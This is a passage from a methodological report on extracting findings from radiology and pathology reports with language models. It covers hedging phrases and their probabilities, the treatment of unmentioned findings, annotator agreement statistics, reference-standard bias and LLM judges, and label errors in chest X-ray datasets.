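The difference between treating doctors and pathologists was statistically significant only for "compatible with". But the averages hide large disagreements between individuals. Some treating doctors rated "cannot rule out" 1 and others rated it 10. Almost half of the treating doctors would have started treatment when a bone biopsy was "suspicious for osteosarcoma", while none of the pathologists would. With so few participants, that difference could be due to chance.

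Most participants in the survey would treat after reading "cannot exclude" but not after reading "cannot rule out", although the phrases mean the same thing in ordinary English. The survey used "cannot exclude" only for a possible fungal infection of the lung and "cannot rule out" only for a possible cancer of the pancreas, so it can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the diagnosis. The risks of treatment may explain the difference.

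Larger surveys suggest that doctors agree more on how the phrases rank than on their exact strength. The 160 physicians in Prieto and colleagues' survey ranked "consistent with" above "suspicious for", and "suspicious for" above "suggestive of", but individual scores varied widely. Gibson, McKinnon and Bentley (2022), in *Communicating certainty in pathology reports*, found the strongest agreement on "diagnostic of" and "consistent with".

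Attempts to assign a level of certainty to each phrase have produced conflicting numbers. For pathology, Prieto and colleagues propose more than 75% for "consistent with", 50% to 75% for "suspicious for" and 25% to 50% for "suggestive of". *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication*, a standard vocabulary for cancer scans, assigns about 75% to "suggestive of" and more than 90% to "consistent with". A model that applied the imaging scale to a pathology report would treat "suggestive of lymphoma" as much more certain than the pathologist may have intended. Even within radiology, *Reporting Practice Matters* treats "consistent with atelectasis" and "likely represents atelectasis" as equally certain, though not every reader would agree.

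Such differences affect patients. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* cites a finding by Rosenkrantz that the wording "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" carried a 75% likelihood of a follow-up scan, compared with 2% for a plainly benign wording. An extraction system that reduces both wordings to "cyst" would make the extra scans look unnecessary.

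### Turning phrases into probabilities

A researcher may want a number for each doubtful finding instead of a single "uncertain" category. Rabaey and colleagues developed a method for this and used it to build Lunguage++, an extended version of an existing dataset called Lunguage. Of the 14,049 findings in Lunguage, 2,066 are tentative. The method works as follows:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash picks out the words that express doubt about each of the 2,066 findings. The researchers kept the 42 phrases that appeared at least ten times. The most common were "or" (373 times), "likely" (239) and "may" (215).
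2. Four language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and MedGemma 27B) compare the phrases in pairs. For each comparison, a model reads two sentences from real reports, with the name of the finding hidden, and chooses the one that makes the finding sound more certain. The 42 phrases form 861 pairs, and each model compares every pair ten times with different sentences.
3. TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games, turns the results into a ranking. Every phrase starts with a score of 25, gains points when it "wins" and loses points when it "loses". An unexpected result moves the score further.
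4. Each of the 2,066 statements then enters the ranking like a new player. The models compare it with phrases of similar strength until its position settles. This step takes account of the whole sentence, since "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" convey different degrees of certainty.
5. A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1.

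The formula for the last step is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(μ − μ₀)))

Here μ is the TrueSkill score, μ₀ is the score that corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and α sets the steepness of the curve. To find α and μ₀, the researchers needed two points with known probabilities, which they call anchors. They used the lowest- and highest-ranked phrases, "less likely" (score 7.07) and "most likely" (score 43.44). Two radiologists read ten sentences with each phrase and estimated how probable the finding was. Their estimates averaged 0.170 for "less likely" and 0.839 for "most likely".

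Rearranging the formula gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(μ − μ₀), so the two anchors provide two equations:

- −1.586 = α(7.07 − μ₀)
- 1.651 = α(43.44 − μ₀)

Solving the two equations gives α = 0.089 and μ₀ = 24.89. A statement with a score of 35 then gets a probability of about 0.71. A curve with two adjustable values can always pass through two points, so the anchors don't test whether its shape is correct between them, where most of the statements lie.

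Six clinicians (two radiologists, two general practitioners, an internist and an oncologist) checked the ranking on 50 pairs of phrases. On average they agreed with its order for 78% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Individual clinicians ranged from 66% to 86%. Agreement among the clinicians, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

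The reported kappa may be too high. For the four language models, the paper gives a kappa of 0.86 and raw agreement of about 0.87. But when there are two options and chance agreement is about 50%, raw agreement of 0.87 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.73. If the clinicians' kappa has the same problem, their actual agreement was lower than reported.

The method also scores each finding separately, which loses information when the radiologist is unsure which of two findings is present. For "atelectasis or pneumonia", each finding might get a probability near 0.5, even if the radiologist is nearly certain that the patient has one of them. "Or" is the most common phrase in the list, so this must happen often.

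### Whether the wording matches the outcome

A ranking measures how certain a phrase sounds to its readers, not how often patients described with that phrase have the disease. If "may represent pneumonia" gets a probability of 0.45, the share of such patients who have pneumonia could still be 20% or 70%. Only later tests or the patients' progress could reveal the real figure.

A radiologist's probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often patients turn out to have the condition. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, give the example of a radiologist who estimates a 30% chance of pneumonia for a group of patients, 30% of whom turn out to have it. They represent each phrase that expresses certainty as a range of probabilities, because people use the same words for different degrees of certainty. "Maybe", for instance, could be a curve that peaks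 at 50% and falls towards 0% and 100%. Their method can suggest how a radiologist should change wording, such as replacing some uses of "likely" with "maybe".

Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026), in *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, had the outcomes that Lunguage++ lacks. One radiologist sorted 983 CT reports from a Bangkok hospital by the wording of their conclusions, and the researchers compared the groups with the final diagnoses:

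| Wording | Reports | Patients with appendicitis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Negative, such as "no evidence of appendicitis" | 479 | 4 (0.8%) |
| Indeterminate, such as "possible", "probable" or "cannot be excluded" | 152 | 54 (35.5%) |
| Positive, such as "likely", "consistent with" or simply "appendicitis" | 352 | 335 (95.2%) |

These results support recording "no evidence of" as absent, at least for appendicitis. A yes-or-no field would still lose information, since either answer would be wrong for many of the 152 patients in the middle group. But the percentages apply to whole groups, not to single phrases, and the grouping is debatable because "likely" counts as positive and "probable" as indeterminate. Appendicitis was also common in these patients, at 40%, and the same words about a rare disease would probably be right less often.

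Two other radiologists reread the 152 indeterminate reports in full, without looking at the scans. They moved 33 to the negative group, and the totals imply that only one of those 33 patients had appendicitis. In one reclassified report, the radiologist described a borderline 7 mm appendix and wrote that appendicitis "cannot be excluded". An extraction model should therefore read the whole report before it classifies a doubtful phrase.

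### What silence can hide

A radiologist may leave a finding out of a report because it is absent, too minor to mention or irrelevant to the treating doctor's question. For example, when an intensive care doctor orders an X-ray to check the position of a tube, the radiologist may not mention an enlarged heart.

Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, compared reports with radiologists' separate readings of the same X-rays:

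| Finding | Present on the X-ray but left out of the report | Reports without the finding whose X-ray showed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11.3%) | 16 of 81 (19.8%) |
| Atelectasis | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 21 of 213 (9.9%) |
| Enlarged heart | 14 of 32 (43.8%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

If a report does not mention an enlarged heart, the heart is probably normal, since only 7.2% of X-rays with no mention of it showed enlargement. Yet 14 of the 32 enlarged hearts were not mentioned in the reports, so a study that relied on them would greatly underestimate how common the condition is. The numbers are small, and the rates could be quite different at another hospital.

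How researchers treat silence also changes simple percentages. Suppose 20 of 100 reports describe a finding, 50 rule it out and 30 do not mention it. The finding's frequency is 20% if researchers count silence as absence, but 29% (20 of 70) if they exclude the silent reports. If a tenth of the patients with silent reports actually have the finding, the true figure is 23%. Researchers cannot do this calculation later if the database stores only "yes" and "no".

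Language models also differ in how they treat unmentioned findings. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a checklist of X-ray findings written by another model and a sentence from the doctor's report, then asked whether the checklist supported the sentence. Some sentences correctly ruled out a finding that the checklist did not mention. Gemma-3-4B judged 1% of these sentences supported, MedGemma 79% and Phi-4-mini 97%.

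The researchers then entered "absent" for every missing finding. All the models except Gemma-3-4B now accepted at least 97% of the correct denials, but they also accepted 90% to 97.5% of denials of findings the labels marked as present. Filling in the blanks made the models more consistent but no better at detecting false statements. The labels were generated automatically from the reports, so some may be wrong.

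Test scores for image models also depend on how researchers treat findings that a report doesn't mention. In *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions*, Durugöl, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a model on abdominal CT scans. It scored 92.3 when they skipped unmentioned findings and 88.9 when they counted them as absent, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Findings that were present but unreported may explain part of the drop, although the second score also covers more scans.

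### Adding the findings that a diagnosis implies

A radiologist who writes "congestive heart failure" may not list the signs that led to the diagnosis, so Rabaey and colleagues added them in Lunguage++. With advice from radiologists and an oncologist, they listed the expected signs of 14 common chest diagnoses. They included a sign if experts judged that more than 80% of patients with the diagnosis would have it.

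The program adds these signs whenever a report contains the diagnosis, and some additions trigger others. For heart failure, it adds pulmonary oedema, then consolidation, then opacity (a pale area on the X-ray). It does not mark signs as absent when a report rules out the diagnosis, because "no pneumonia" does not mean "no opacity". It added 4,761 findings to the original 14,049, an increase of about a third.

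Adding typical signs to a report can introduce errors because a particular patient may not have them. If a sign occurs in 80% of patients with a diagnosis, adding it to every report of that diagnosis will be wrong for one patient in five. Errors build up when each inferred finding is used to infer the next. With an 80% chance at each step, the probability of the final sign is at least 64% after two steps and about 51% after three. It may be higher because patients can have the sign for other reasons.

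Lunguage++ gives each added sign the same probability as the diagnosis. If heart failure has a probability of 0.8, so does an enlarged heart. But if 80% of patients with heart failure have an enlarged heart, the diagnosis alone supports a probability of only 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). Rabaey and colleagues acknowledge that equal probabilities are a simplification.

In 107 cases, an added finding contradicted the original report, for example by restoring a pulmonary oedema that the radiologist had described as resolved. The program keeps the radiologist's version in such conflicts. These cases are a small share of the additions, but most added signs are not mentioned in the original report, so the text can't contradict them. The researchers did not check the X-rays, which are the only way to tell how many additions are wrong. Some additions, such as breathlessness in the list for heart failure, are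 not visible on an X-ray.

This kind of inference may be useful for studying how radiologists reason, but it is unsuitable for establishing facts about individual patients. Applying the same logic in pathology would mean filling every blank ER field with "positive", since that is the usual result in invasive breast cancer. Most of those values would be right, but the wrong ones could lead doctors to offer endocrine therapy to patients it is unlikely to help. Researchers who add inferred values should store them separately from what the doctor wrote.

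### The answers a form should allow

A model can make the same kind of inference without being told to. If a form allows only "involved" or "clear" for the margin, and the report does not mention the margin, both permitted answers are inventions. The model will probably choose "clear", because most margins are clear. Constrained decoding makes this worse when the list of permitted answers is incomplete, because it prevents the model from writing that the report lacks the information. *Digital Registrar* had a similar problem when its model invented HER2 percentages to fill an unnecessary field.

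A form for findings therefore needs at least five values:

| Value | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The doctor states the finding | "Lymphovascular invasion present" |
| Absent | The doctor rules it out | "No lymphovascular invasion" |
| Indeterminate | The doctor mentions it without settling the question | "Suspicious for lymphovascular invasion" |
| Not stated | The report contains nothing about it | "Invasive ductal carcinoma, grade 2" |
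| Not applicable | The question does not arise | Number of positive lymph nodes when the surgeon removed none |

Marking a field "not applicable" rather than "not stated" prevents a search for information that doesn't exist. A missing lymph node count may be worth looking for in another document, but not if the surgeon removed no nodes. The margin in the example biopsy report from the first section would also be "not applicable" on this form, because a core biopsy removes only a sample of the tumour and has no surgical margin.

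The label "indeterminate" covers several situations that may need different action. A HER2 score of 2+ needs a gene test, while a heart the radiologist could not assess may need another X-ray. Storing the doctor's exact phrase beside the value preserves the difference between them. It also lets a researcher decide later whether to count "suspicious for" as a case, without extracting the data again.

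The form also needs a rule for reports that mention a finding more than once. Durugöl and colleagues record a finding as present if any mention is positive, absent if every mention is negative, and uncertain otherwise. A report with "possible effusion" in the findings and "no effusion" in the conclusion would be recorded as uncertain. This rule is a sensible default for a single scan, but it fails when an addendum corrects an earlier positive mention, because the finding would still be recorded as present.

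## How annotators decide the correct answer

Two careful annotators can choose different values for the same report. If one records "suspicious for lymphovascular invasion" as present and the other as indeterminate, a model can match only one of them. Researchers therefore have to agree on the correct answers before they can score a model, and how they do so affects the score.

### From guidelines to a reference standard

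A careful project usually has five steps:

1. Clinicians and researchers write guidelines that define each field, its permitted values and the treatment of awkward cases.
2. In a joint pilot, annotators work through a small set of reports together and revise the guidelines where they were unclear.
3. Two annotators read the same reports separately, which is called double reading.
4. A third person adjudicates, which means choosing the final answer wherever the two differ.
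5. Once agreement is high enough, one annotator reads each remaining report alone.

In *A comparative study of large language model-based zero-shot inference*, Sushil, Zack and colleagues (2024) used 769 breast cancer pathology reports from the University of California, San Francisco. Two oncology fellows (doctors training as cancer specialists) annotated the first reports together, then divided the 570 training reports between them. Both read all 100 test reports, and a third reviewer resolved their disagreements. Double reading is most useful for the test set because a wrong answer there directly affects the published score, while a few mistakes in a training set do less harm.

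Guidelines also contain conventions that a reader could not infer from the report alone. The study's preprint, *A comparative study of zero-shot inference with large language models* (2024), includes the full set. If a report describes several tumours, annotators record the values of the "worst" one. If the pathologist wrote only "margin clear", they record a distance of at least 2 mm. A model that answered "not stated" would be marked wrong, even though its answer is arguably more faithful to the text.

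Some rules deal with errors introduced by de-identification. The software sometimes mistook a grade written as a fraction, such as 3/5, for a date and replaced it with another date. Annotators had to infer the grade from the surrounding text or mark it as unknown.

Writing annotation guidelines can take longer than applying them. Vijayaraghavan, Kawatra and colleagues (2026), in *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models*, annotated 400 kidney biopsy reports from Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. They developed the guidelines on 100 of these reports, in three meetings with clinicians over three months. They expanded the original seven fields to nine and changed the final diagnosis from a code to free text so that it could include details such as the grade of transplant rejection. They had to revisit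 the finished reports after every change to the fields, and they redid all their annotations twice.

The same written rules can help a model. When Vijayaraghavan and colleagues added their guidelines to a zero-shot prompt, the accuracy of five small models from 2024 rose by 7 to 19 percentage points. The test included the 100 reports they had used to develop the rules, so the gain on new reports could be smaller.

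### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the share of reports on which two annotators give the same answer. This can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators look for lymphovascular invasion in 100 reports:

| | Annotator B: positive | Annotator B: negative |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Annotator A: positive** | 10 | 5 |
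| **Annotator A: negative** | 5 | 80 |

The two annotators agree on 90 of the 100 reports, so the observed agreement, Pₒ, is 0.90. But each answers "negative" 85% of the time and "positive" 15% of the time, so they would often agree even if they answered at random at those rates. Both would say "positive" in 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 of reports and "negative" in 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. The chance agreement, Pₑ, is the sum, 0.745.

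Cohen's kappa measures how far the annotators got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative value means that the annotators agree less often than chance would predict. The same raw agreement can produce very different kappas. In each row below, the annotators disagree on ten reports, with each of them saying "positive" in five:

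| Both positive | Both negative | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 45 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.745 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 88 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.23 |

James's guide to agreement measures, *Counting on Consensus* (2026), calls a low kappa despite high raw agreement the "kappa paradox". The low value in the last row is informative, because the annotators agreed on only 2 of the 12 reports that either of them called positive. It is also unstable, since kappa would rise from 0.23 to 0.35 if one annotator changed a single answer to match the other's "positive". *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found the same pattern in four sets of real texts with fewer than 14% positive labels, where raw agreement was above 85% but the chance-corrected score was below 0.45.

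A single word such as "good" is a poor summary of agreement. On Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale, 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 is "substantial", so the worked example's unrounded kappa of 0.608 falls between the two labels. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) argues against universal cut-offs partly because, with more than two annotators, the lowest possible score depends on how common each answer is. It is more useful to publish the table of answers, or at least the raw agreement, the kappa and a confidence interval.

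Cohen's kappa works for two annotators who label the same reports. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators, and they don't all have to read every report. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, here 0.10. Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, which we calculate by pooling everyone's answers. The two annotators gave 200 answers, 30 positive and 170 negative, and two answers drawn at random from that pool would differ about 25.6% of the time, so Dₑ is about 0.256. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10 / 0.256, or about 0.61, almost the same as kappa.

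With alpha, researchers can also count some disagreements as worse than others. If two annotators record tumour grades of 1 and 3, for example, that can count as a larger disagreement than 1 and 2. Sushil and colleagues chose alpha because some of their fields allow several answers, such as the parts of the body that the pathologist examined.

Agreement between annotators doesn't show that their answers are right, since two people can misread a sentence in the same way. Annotators can also contradict their own earlier answers. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that researchers rarely report how often this happens, although they could measure it by giving annotators some of the same reports again a few weeks later.

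### Agreement on 769 breast cancer reports

Across the 12 fields that Sushil and colleagues annotated, alpha averaged 0.85. The preprint gives the value for each field:

| Field | Alpha |
|---|---:|
| Lymphovascular invasion | 0.97 |
| Margins of the invasive cancer | 0.93 |
| PR | 0.90 |
| Number of lymph nodes with cancer | 0.89 |
| ER | 0.85 |
| Grade | 0.85 |
| Sites with disease | 0.85 |
| Tumour type | 0.82 |
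| Type of biopsy or operation | 0.80 |
| HER2 | 0.80 |
| Sites examined | 0.79 |
| DCIS margins | 0.77 |

These values are high, although "unknown" was the most common answer for 8 of the 12 fields. Software had also highlighted passages about stage, lymph nodes, tumour size and tumour type in advance. This saves time, but it may steer both annotators to the same sentence and raise agreement slightly.

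An independent reviewer looked for the reasons annotators disagreed on the 199 validation and test reports. Annotators differed over which of several samples was the worst and sometimes recorded facts from the patient's history as current findings. Some reports were ambiguous in their language or clinical meaning. Annotators were also inconsistent in applying the rules for grade, reports of genetic tests and the catch-all categories "other tissues" and "others".

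Better guidelines could prevent many of these disagreements, but not all. HER2 may have scored lower than PR because annotators had to record every result from the gene test as "equivocal positive" or "equivocal negative". This rule was based on the assumption that laboratories run the test only after an equivocal stain, which is not always true, according to the guidelines themselves.

Adjudication did not remove every error either. In one test report, the pathologist describes strong staining for both ER and PR in 90% of the tumour cells, but the published example gives the reference answer for PR as "negative" and marks a model's "positive" as a mistake. Unless the two answers were swapped in the table, the reference answer was wrong. According to the paper's list of contributions, the adjudicator belonged to the project's Master of Engineering team. An engineer can check whether annotators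 followed a rule, but interpreting an ambiguous diagnosis requires a pathologist or an oncologist.

### Where annotators and GPT-4 had trouble

Sushil and colleagues then tested several models on the 100 test reports and scored them by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. Zero-shot GPT-4 averaged 0.86 across the 12 fields. An older type of neural network, trained on the 570 reports, averaged about 0.75, and GPT-3.5 averaged 0.55. GPT-4's lead over the trained network was statistically significant only for the margins of the invasive cancer.

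The preprint differs from the published version in describing 13 tasks instead of 12, giving GPT-4 an average of 0.83, and reporting a significant lead for ER as well as margins. It identifies the annotators only as medical students or oncology fellows, without specifying who read which reports. In the published version, the fellows read the training and test reports, and three medical students read the 99 validation reports. The published version is the better source for everything except the alpha values and the guidelines, which the preprint prints in full.

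This version of GPT-4 dates from March 2023, so its score is mainly of historical interest. Its errors are still instructive, because many of them occurred where the annotators had also struggled:

| Difficulty | Annotators | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | Sometimes recorded old findings as current | Reported ER, PR and grade from the history |
| Several samples | Disagreed about which was worst | Reported a positive margin from before the final operation |
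| Grade | Applied the guidelines inconsistently | Gave the nuclear grade as the overall grade |
| Catch-all categories | Used them inconsistently | Used them inconsistently |
| Lymphovascular invasion | Agreed almost perfectly (0.97) | Confused "unknown" with "absent" |
| Several measured margins | Agreed well (0.93) | Failed to pick the smallest distance |

The nuclear grade error is an example of the problem described in the section on grading. In the published example, the tumour has a nuclear grade of 2 and an overall grade of 1, and GPT-4 gave the overall grade as 2. Sushil and colleagues say this happened when a report did not discuss the overall grade, but in their example the overall grade appears three lines below the nuclear grade, so the model seems to have chosen the wrong number even though the report contained the right one.

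One of the history errors is less clearly an error. The report mentions an earlier biopsy at another hospital that found "high-grade ductal carcinoma". GPT-4 answered grade 3, and the reference answer was "unknown". Under the guidelines, annotators should ignore a grade that appears only in the history, but they should also record a grade from another centre even if the university's own pathologists have not confirmed it. Both rules apply to this biopsy. GPT-4 did break the instruction in its prompt not to use the history, but a careful annotator could have given the same answer.

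In another report, only rare cells (1%) stained for PR. GPT-4 answered "negative", perhaps because "rare" sounds negative. The correct answer is "positive", because the clinical cut-off is 1%. The annotators had a different rule, which counted PR that is "barely present" as positive. The two rules give the same answer at 1%, but at 0.5% a pathologist would call the result negative, while an annotator who followed the guidelines literally might record it as positive.

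The last two rows of the table show that a field can be easy for people and hard for a model. Annotators knew that lymphovascular invasion was "unknown" when a report didn't mention it, and they recognized that a margin of 0.1 cm is only 1 mm. High agreement among annotators therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will do well, but it makes the model's errors easier to interpret because the reference answers are less likely to be wrong.

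### Whether human agreement limits a model's score

In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to argue that a model can do better than the level at which people agree with each other. Researchers often assume that it cannot.

Suppose two annotators fill in a yes-or-no field, each is right in 90% of reports, and their errors are independent. They agree in 82% of reports, because both are right in 81% and both are wrong in 1%. A model that was always right would agree with each annotator in 90% of reports, which is more often than the annotators agree with each other.

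Adjudication raises the limit further. If the adjudicator is also right 90% of the time, the final answers are right in 97.2% of reports. This is the 81% where both annotators were right plus nine tenths of the 18% where they differed. A perfect model would score 97.2% against these answers, and each annotator would score 91%. The adjudicated answers are more accurate than either annotator's because the two rarely make the same mistake.

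The two annotators' errors may be related. If a confusing sentence leads both to the same wrong answer, the adjudicator never sees it, and a model that reads the sentence correctly loses a point. The wrong answers that remain after adjudication limit the measurable score, and an agreement statistic can't show how many there are.

Some reports have no single right answer. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) questions the usual assumption that there is one true label and every disagreement between annotators is noise. If a report says "suspicious for lymphovascular invasion" and the adjudicator must choose "present" or "absent", the label records a certainty that the pathologist did not express. If the form has no "indeterminate" option, it would help to publish both annotators' answers beside the final one.

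Low agreement still suggests that the guidelines are unclear, the reports are ambiguous or the annotators need more training. It also suggests that a model's score on that field depends partly on whose interpretation became the standard. But researchers should not compare annotator agreement directly with a model's score when the measures differ. Sushil and colleagues report an alpha of 0.85 for people and an F1 of 0.86 for GPT-4, but these similar values don't show that the model performs as well as the annotators. A fair comparison would score each annotator and the model against the same adjudicated answers with the same measure.

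### When the tested model helps set the answers

Double reading is expensive, so some teams replace one of the readers with a model. *Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports* did this with British breast cancer reports. A trained annotator and a May 2024 version of GPT-4o each extracted 51 fields from 111 reports. The researchers used 28 reports to develop the prompt and the other 83 for the test.

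If GPT-4o and the annotator gave the same answer, the researchers accepted it as correct without further review. A physician decided the rest, seeing the two answers in random order without knowing which came from the model. These are the results for the 4,232 values in the test:

| Outcome | Values |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4o and the annotator agreed | 3,884 |
| Physician sided with GPT-4o | 184 |
| Physician sided with the annotator | 154 |
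| Physician chose a third answer | 10 |

GPT-4o's accuracy was (3,884 + 184) / 4,232 = 96.1%, and the annotator's was (3,884 + 154) / 4,232 = 95.4%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the two were comparable.

GPT-4o helped write the answers used to score it. The 3,884 values on which it and the annotator agreed were counted as correct, so both were certain to score at least 91.8%, whether or not those values were right. The other models had no guaranteed minimum. Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 94.7%, would have been marked wrong if it correctly read a value that GPT-4o and the annotator had both misread. The comparison between GPT-4o and Llama is therefore weaker evidence than it would appear from the scores alone.

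The researchers acknowledge this bias but expect it to be small. They argue that a person and a language model work so differently that they would share errors mainly by chance, or because of poor data that would affect every model. The published error rates imply that GPT-4o and the annotator would both be wrong on about eight values if their errors were unrelated. But the physician found ten values on which both were wrong and gave different answers, and this count excludes cases in which they gave the same wrong answer. Ten is a small number, but it suggests that the same values were difficult for both.

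Most of those ten values concerned the size of the whole tumour or the closest margin. Different sections of a report sometimes gave conflicting figures for these fields, and the study's definitions did not specify which figure to use, whether to measure the invasive cancer or the DCIS, or how to handle results such as "<1 mm". With definitions this unclear, two readers can easily agree on an answer the researchers did not intend.

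A more serious problem is that the physician had help from a separate copy of GPT-4o. Like the physician, this copy was not told which answer came from the model, but it would tend to read an ambiguous sentence the same way as the first copy. GPT-4o finished only 30 values ahead of the annotator. If the second copy's advice changed the physician's decision in GPT-4o's favor in just 16 of the 348 disputes, the annotator would have come first without it.

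The test also favoured GPT-4o, to a lesser degree, because the annotator worked from the original paper reports while the physician saw only text that software had scanned and de-identified. If the software lost a detail, the annotator's correct answer could look made up. The researchers reduced this problem by accepting the annotator's answer wherever the physician suspected a scanning error, but this did not correct for errors the physician missed.

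The study supports the claim that GPT-4o was about as accurate as one trained annotator on these reports. It can't show which was better, and it probably overstates the accuracy of both. In a stronger design, annotators would finish the reference standard before any model was run on the test reports. Where that is too expensive, a physician could review a random sample of the agreed values without a model's help. If a sample of 300 contained no errors, the error rate among the agreed values would probably be below 1%. *Digital Registrar* included a similar check.

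### When a model compares the answers

Even with a perfect reference standard, evaluators need a way to decide whether an answer matches it. This is simple for a grade or a number but hard for free text, because "chronic rejection, mild" and "mild chronic rejection" are different strings with the same meaning. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues therefore used a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, as an automatic judge. It answered "true" if two phrases described equivalent or similar concepts and "false" otherwise.

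The team used the judge to find reports that a clinician should review. For each report, the judge compared the answers from two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with each other and with the reference answer. It flagged a disagreement in 96.8% of the final diagnoses. But when the team scored each model separately against the reference, the judge accepted 88.5% of Gemma's diagnoses and 91.3% of Llama's.

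The figures seem to contradict each other. If the judge accepted 88.5% of one model's answers and 91.3% of the other's, it must have accepted both in at least 79.8% of reports. Yet it found full agreement between the two models in only 3.2%. So in at least about three quarters of reports, it accepted both answers as matching the reference but did not find that they fully agreed with each other.

This can happen because two answers can each resemble the reference without resembling each other. For example, if the reference is "no rejection, chronic changes", one model may answer "no rejection" and the other "chronic changes". The judge was also wrong in 28 of 300 test comparisons, and it changed its verdict in about 6% of another set when the researchers swapped the order of the phrases. When the researchers read the flagged diagnoses themselves, they found many that meant the same thing.

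The 96.8% is therefore mostly due to the judge's errors and is a poor measure of how often the models disagreed. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues suggest that too many alerts may be acceptable in a hospital, where missing a real disagreement is worse than an unnecessary review. That is reasonable for a tool that flags a tenth of reports, but a tool that flags nearly all of them saves the clinician no work.

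A lenient judge, by contrast, inflates accuracy. If it accepts "no rejection" as equivalent to "no rejection, chronic changes", the model gets full credit for an answer that omits the kidney damage. The scores of 88.5% and 91.3% could therefore be too high, even though the disagreement rate is also too high. The judge also belongs to the same family as one of the models it scored, and language models tend to favour text from their own family.

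The researchers propose separating the rejection grade from the disease, which would let a program compare more answers exactly. For any remaining text, a clinician should check a sample of the judge's decisions, including some where it accepted the answer. The results also show that agreement between models is not enough to establish the correct answer. Across all nine fields, Gemma and Llama gave the same wrong answer for 504 of 3,600 values (14%), so a reference standard built from their shared answers would have included these errors.

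## Training and testing image models with labels taken from reports

The previous sections counted an extracted value as correct if it matched the report. But developers train image models on scans with labels such as "pneumonia: present", and these labels should be true of the scan itself. A labeller is a program or model that assigns findings to an image by reading its report. It never processes the image, so it can interpret every sentence correctly and still produce a wrong label.

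Developers accept this risk because outlining tumours takes radiologists a long time. According to *Report Supervision*, one tumour on a 3D scan can take 30 minutes, and a private collection of 3,488 scans with outlined pancreatic tumours took eight radiologists five years. Hospitals already have a report for almost every scan. The researchers added 41,418 scans with reports to that collection and trained a model to outline tumours that matched the number, size and location given in each report. When labels are this detailed, even a small extraction error can matter. If the language model returns a tumour's previous size, the image model learns to outline the wrong volume.

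### From image to label

A label passes through several steps, and each can add its own errors:

| Step | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner produces the image | The disease is hard to see | A small pneumothorax (air around the lung) on a frontal X-ray |
| A radiologist interprets the image | The radiologist misses a finding or draws the line in a different place | One radiologist calls a borderline heart enlarged and another calls it normal |
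| The radiologist writes the report | The report omits a finding that needs no action | An old pacemaker |
| The labeller reads the report | It misreads a denial, a doubtful phrase or the patient's history | "No pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia: present" |
| Developers attach the label to the images | The label does not fit every image | An effusion visible only from the side becomes a label for the front view too |

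The last problem is common because one report often covers several images. MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital, has 377,110 X-rays but only 227,835 reports.

Errors at different steps can also cancel out. If a radiologist leaves out an effusion and the labeller then adds one by mistake, the label is right by accident. Multiplying the accuracy of each step therefore doesn't give the accuracy of the final labels.

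### How early labellers handled negation and doubt

*Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes the main public collections of chest X-rays. The US National Institutes of Health released ChestX-ray14 in 2017, with 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software assigned its 14 labels by extracting keywords from the radiology reports. The reports are not public, so outside researchers can't check the labels against them.

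Stanford University's CheXpert followed in 2019, with 224,316 X-rays and a rule-based labeller that other researchers could reuse. The labeller uses the report's conclusion to give each finding one of four values: positive, negative, uncertain, or blank if the conclusion doesn't mention it. A separate label, "No Finding", is positive only if the conclusion mentions no abnormality. Researchers used the same program to label MIMIC-CXR. For PadChest, a Spanish collection of more than 160,000 X-rays, radiologists labelled about 27% of the reports by hand and a neural network labelled the rest.

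CheXpert's four values distinguish uncertain findings from unmentioned ones, but most image models learn from yes-or-no labels. Developers usually changed "blank" to "negative". They changed "uncertain" to either "positive" or "negative", making the same choice for every image, which ignores how hedging phrases differ in strength.

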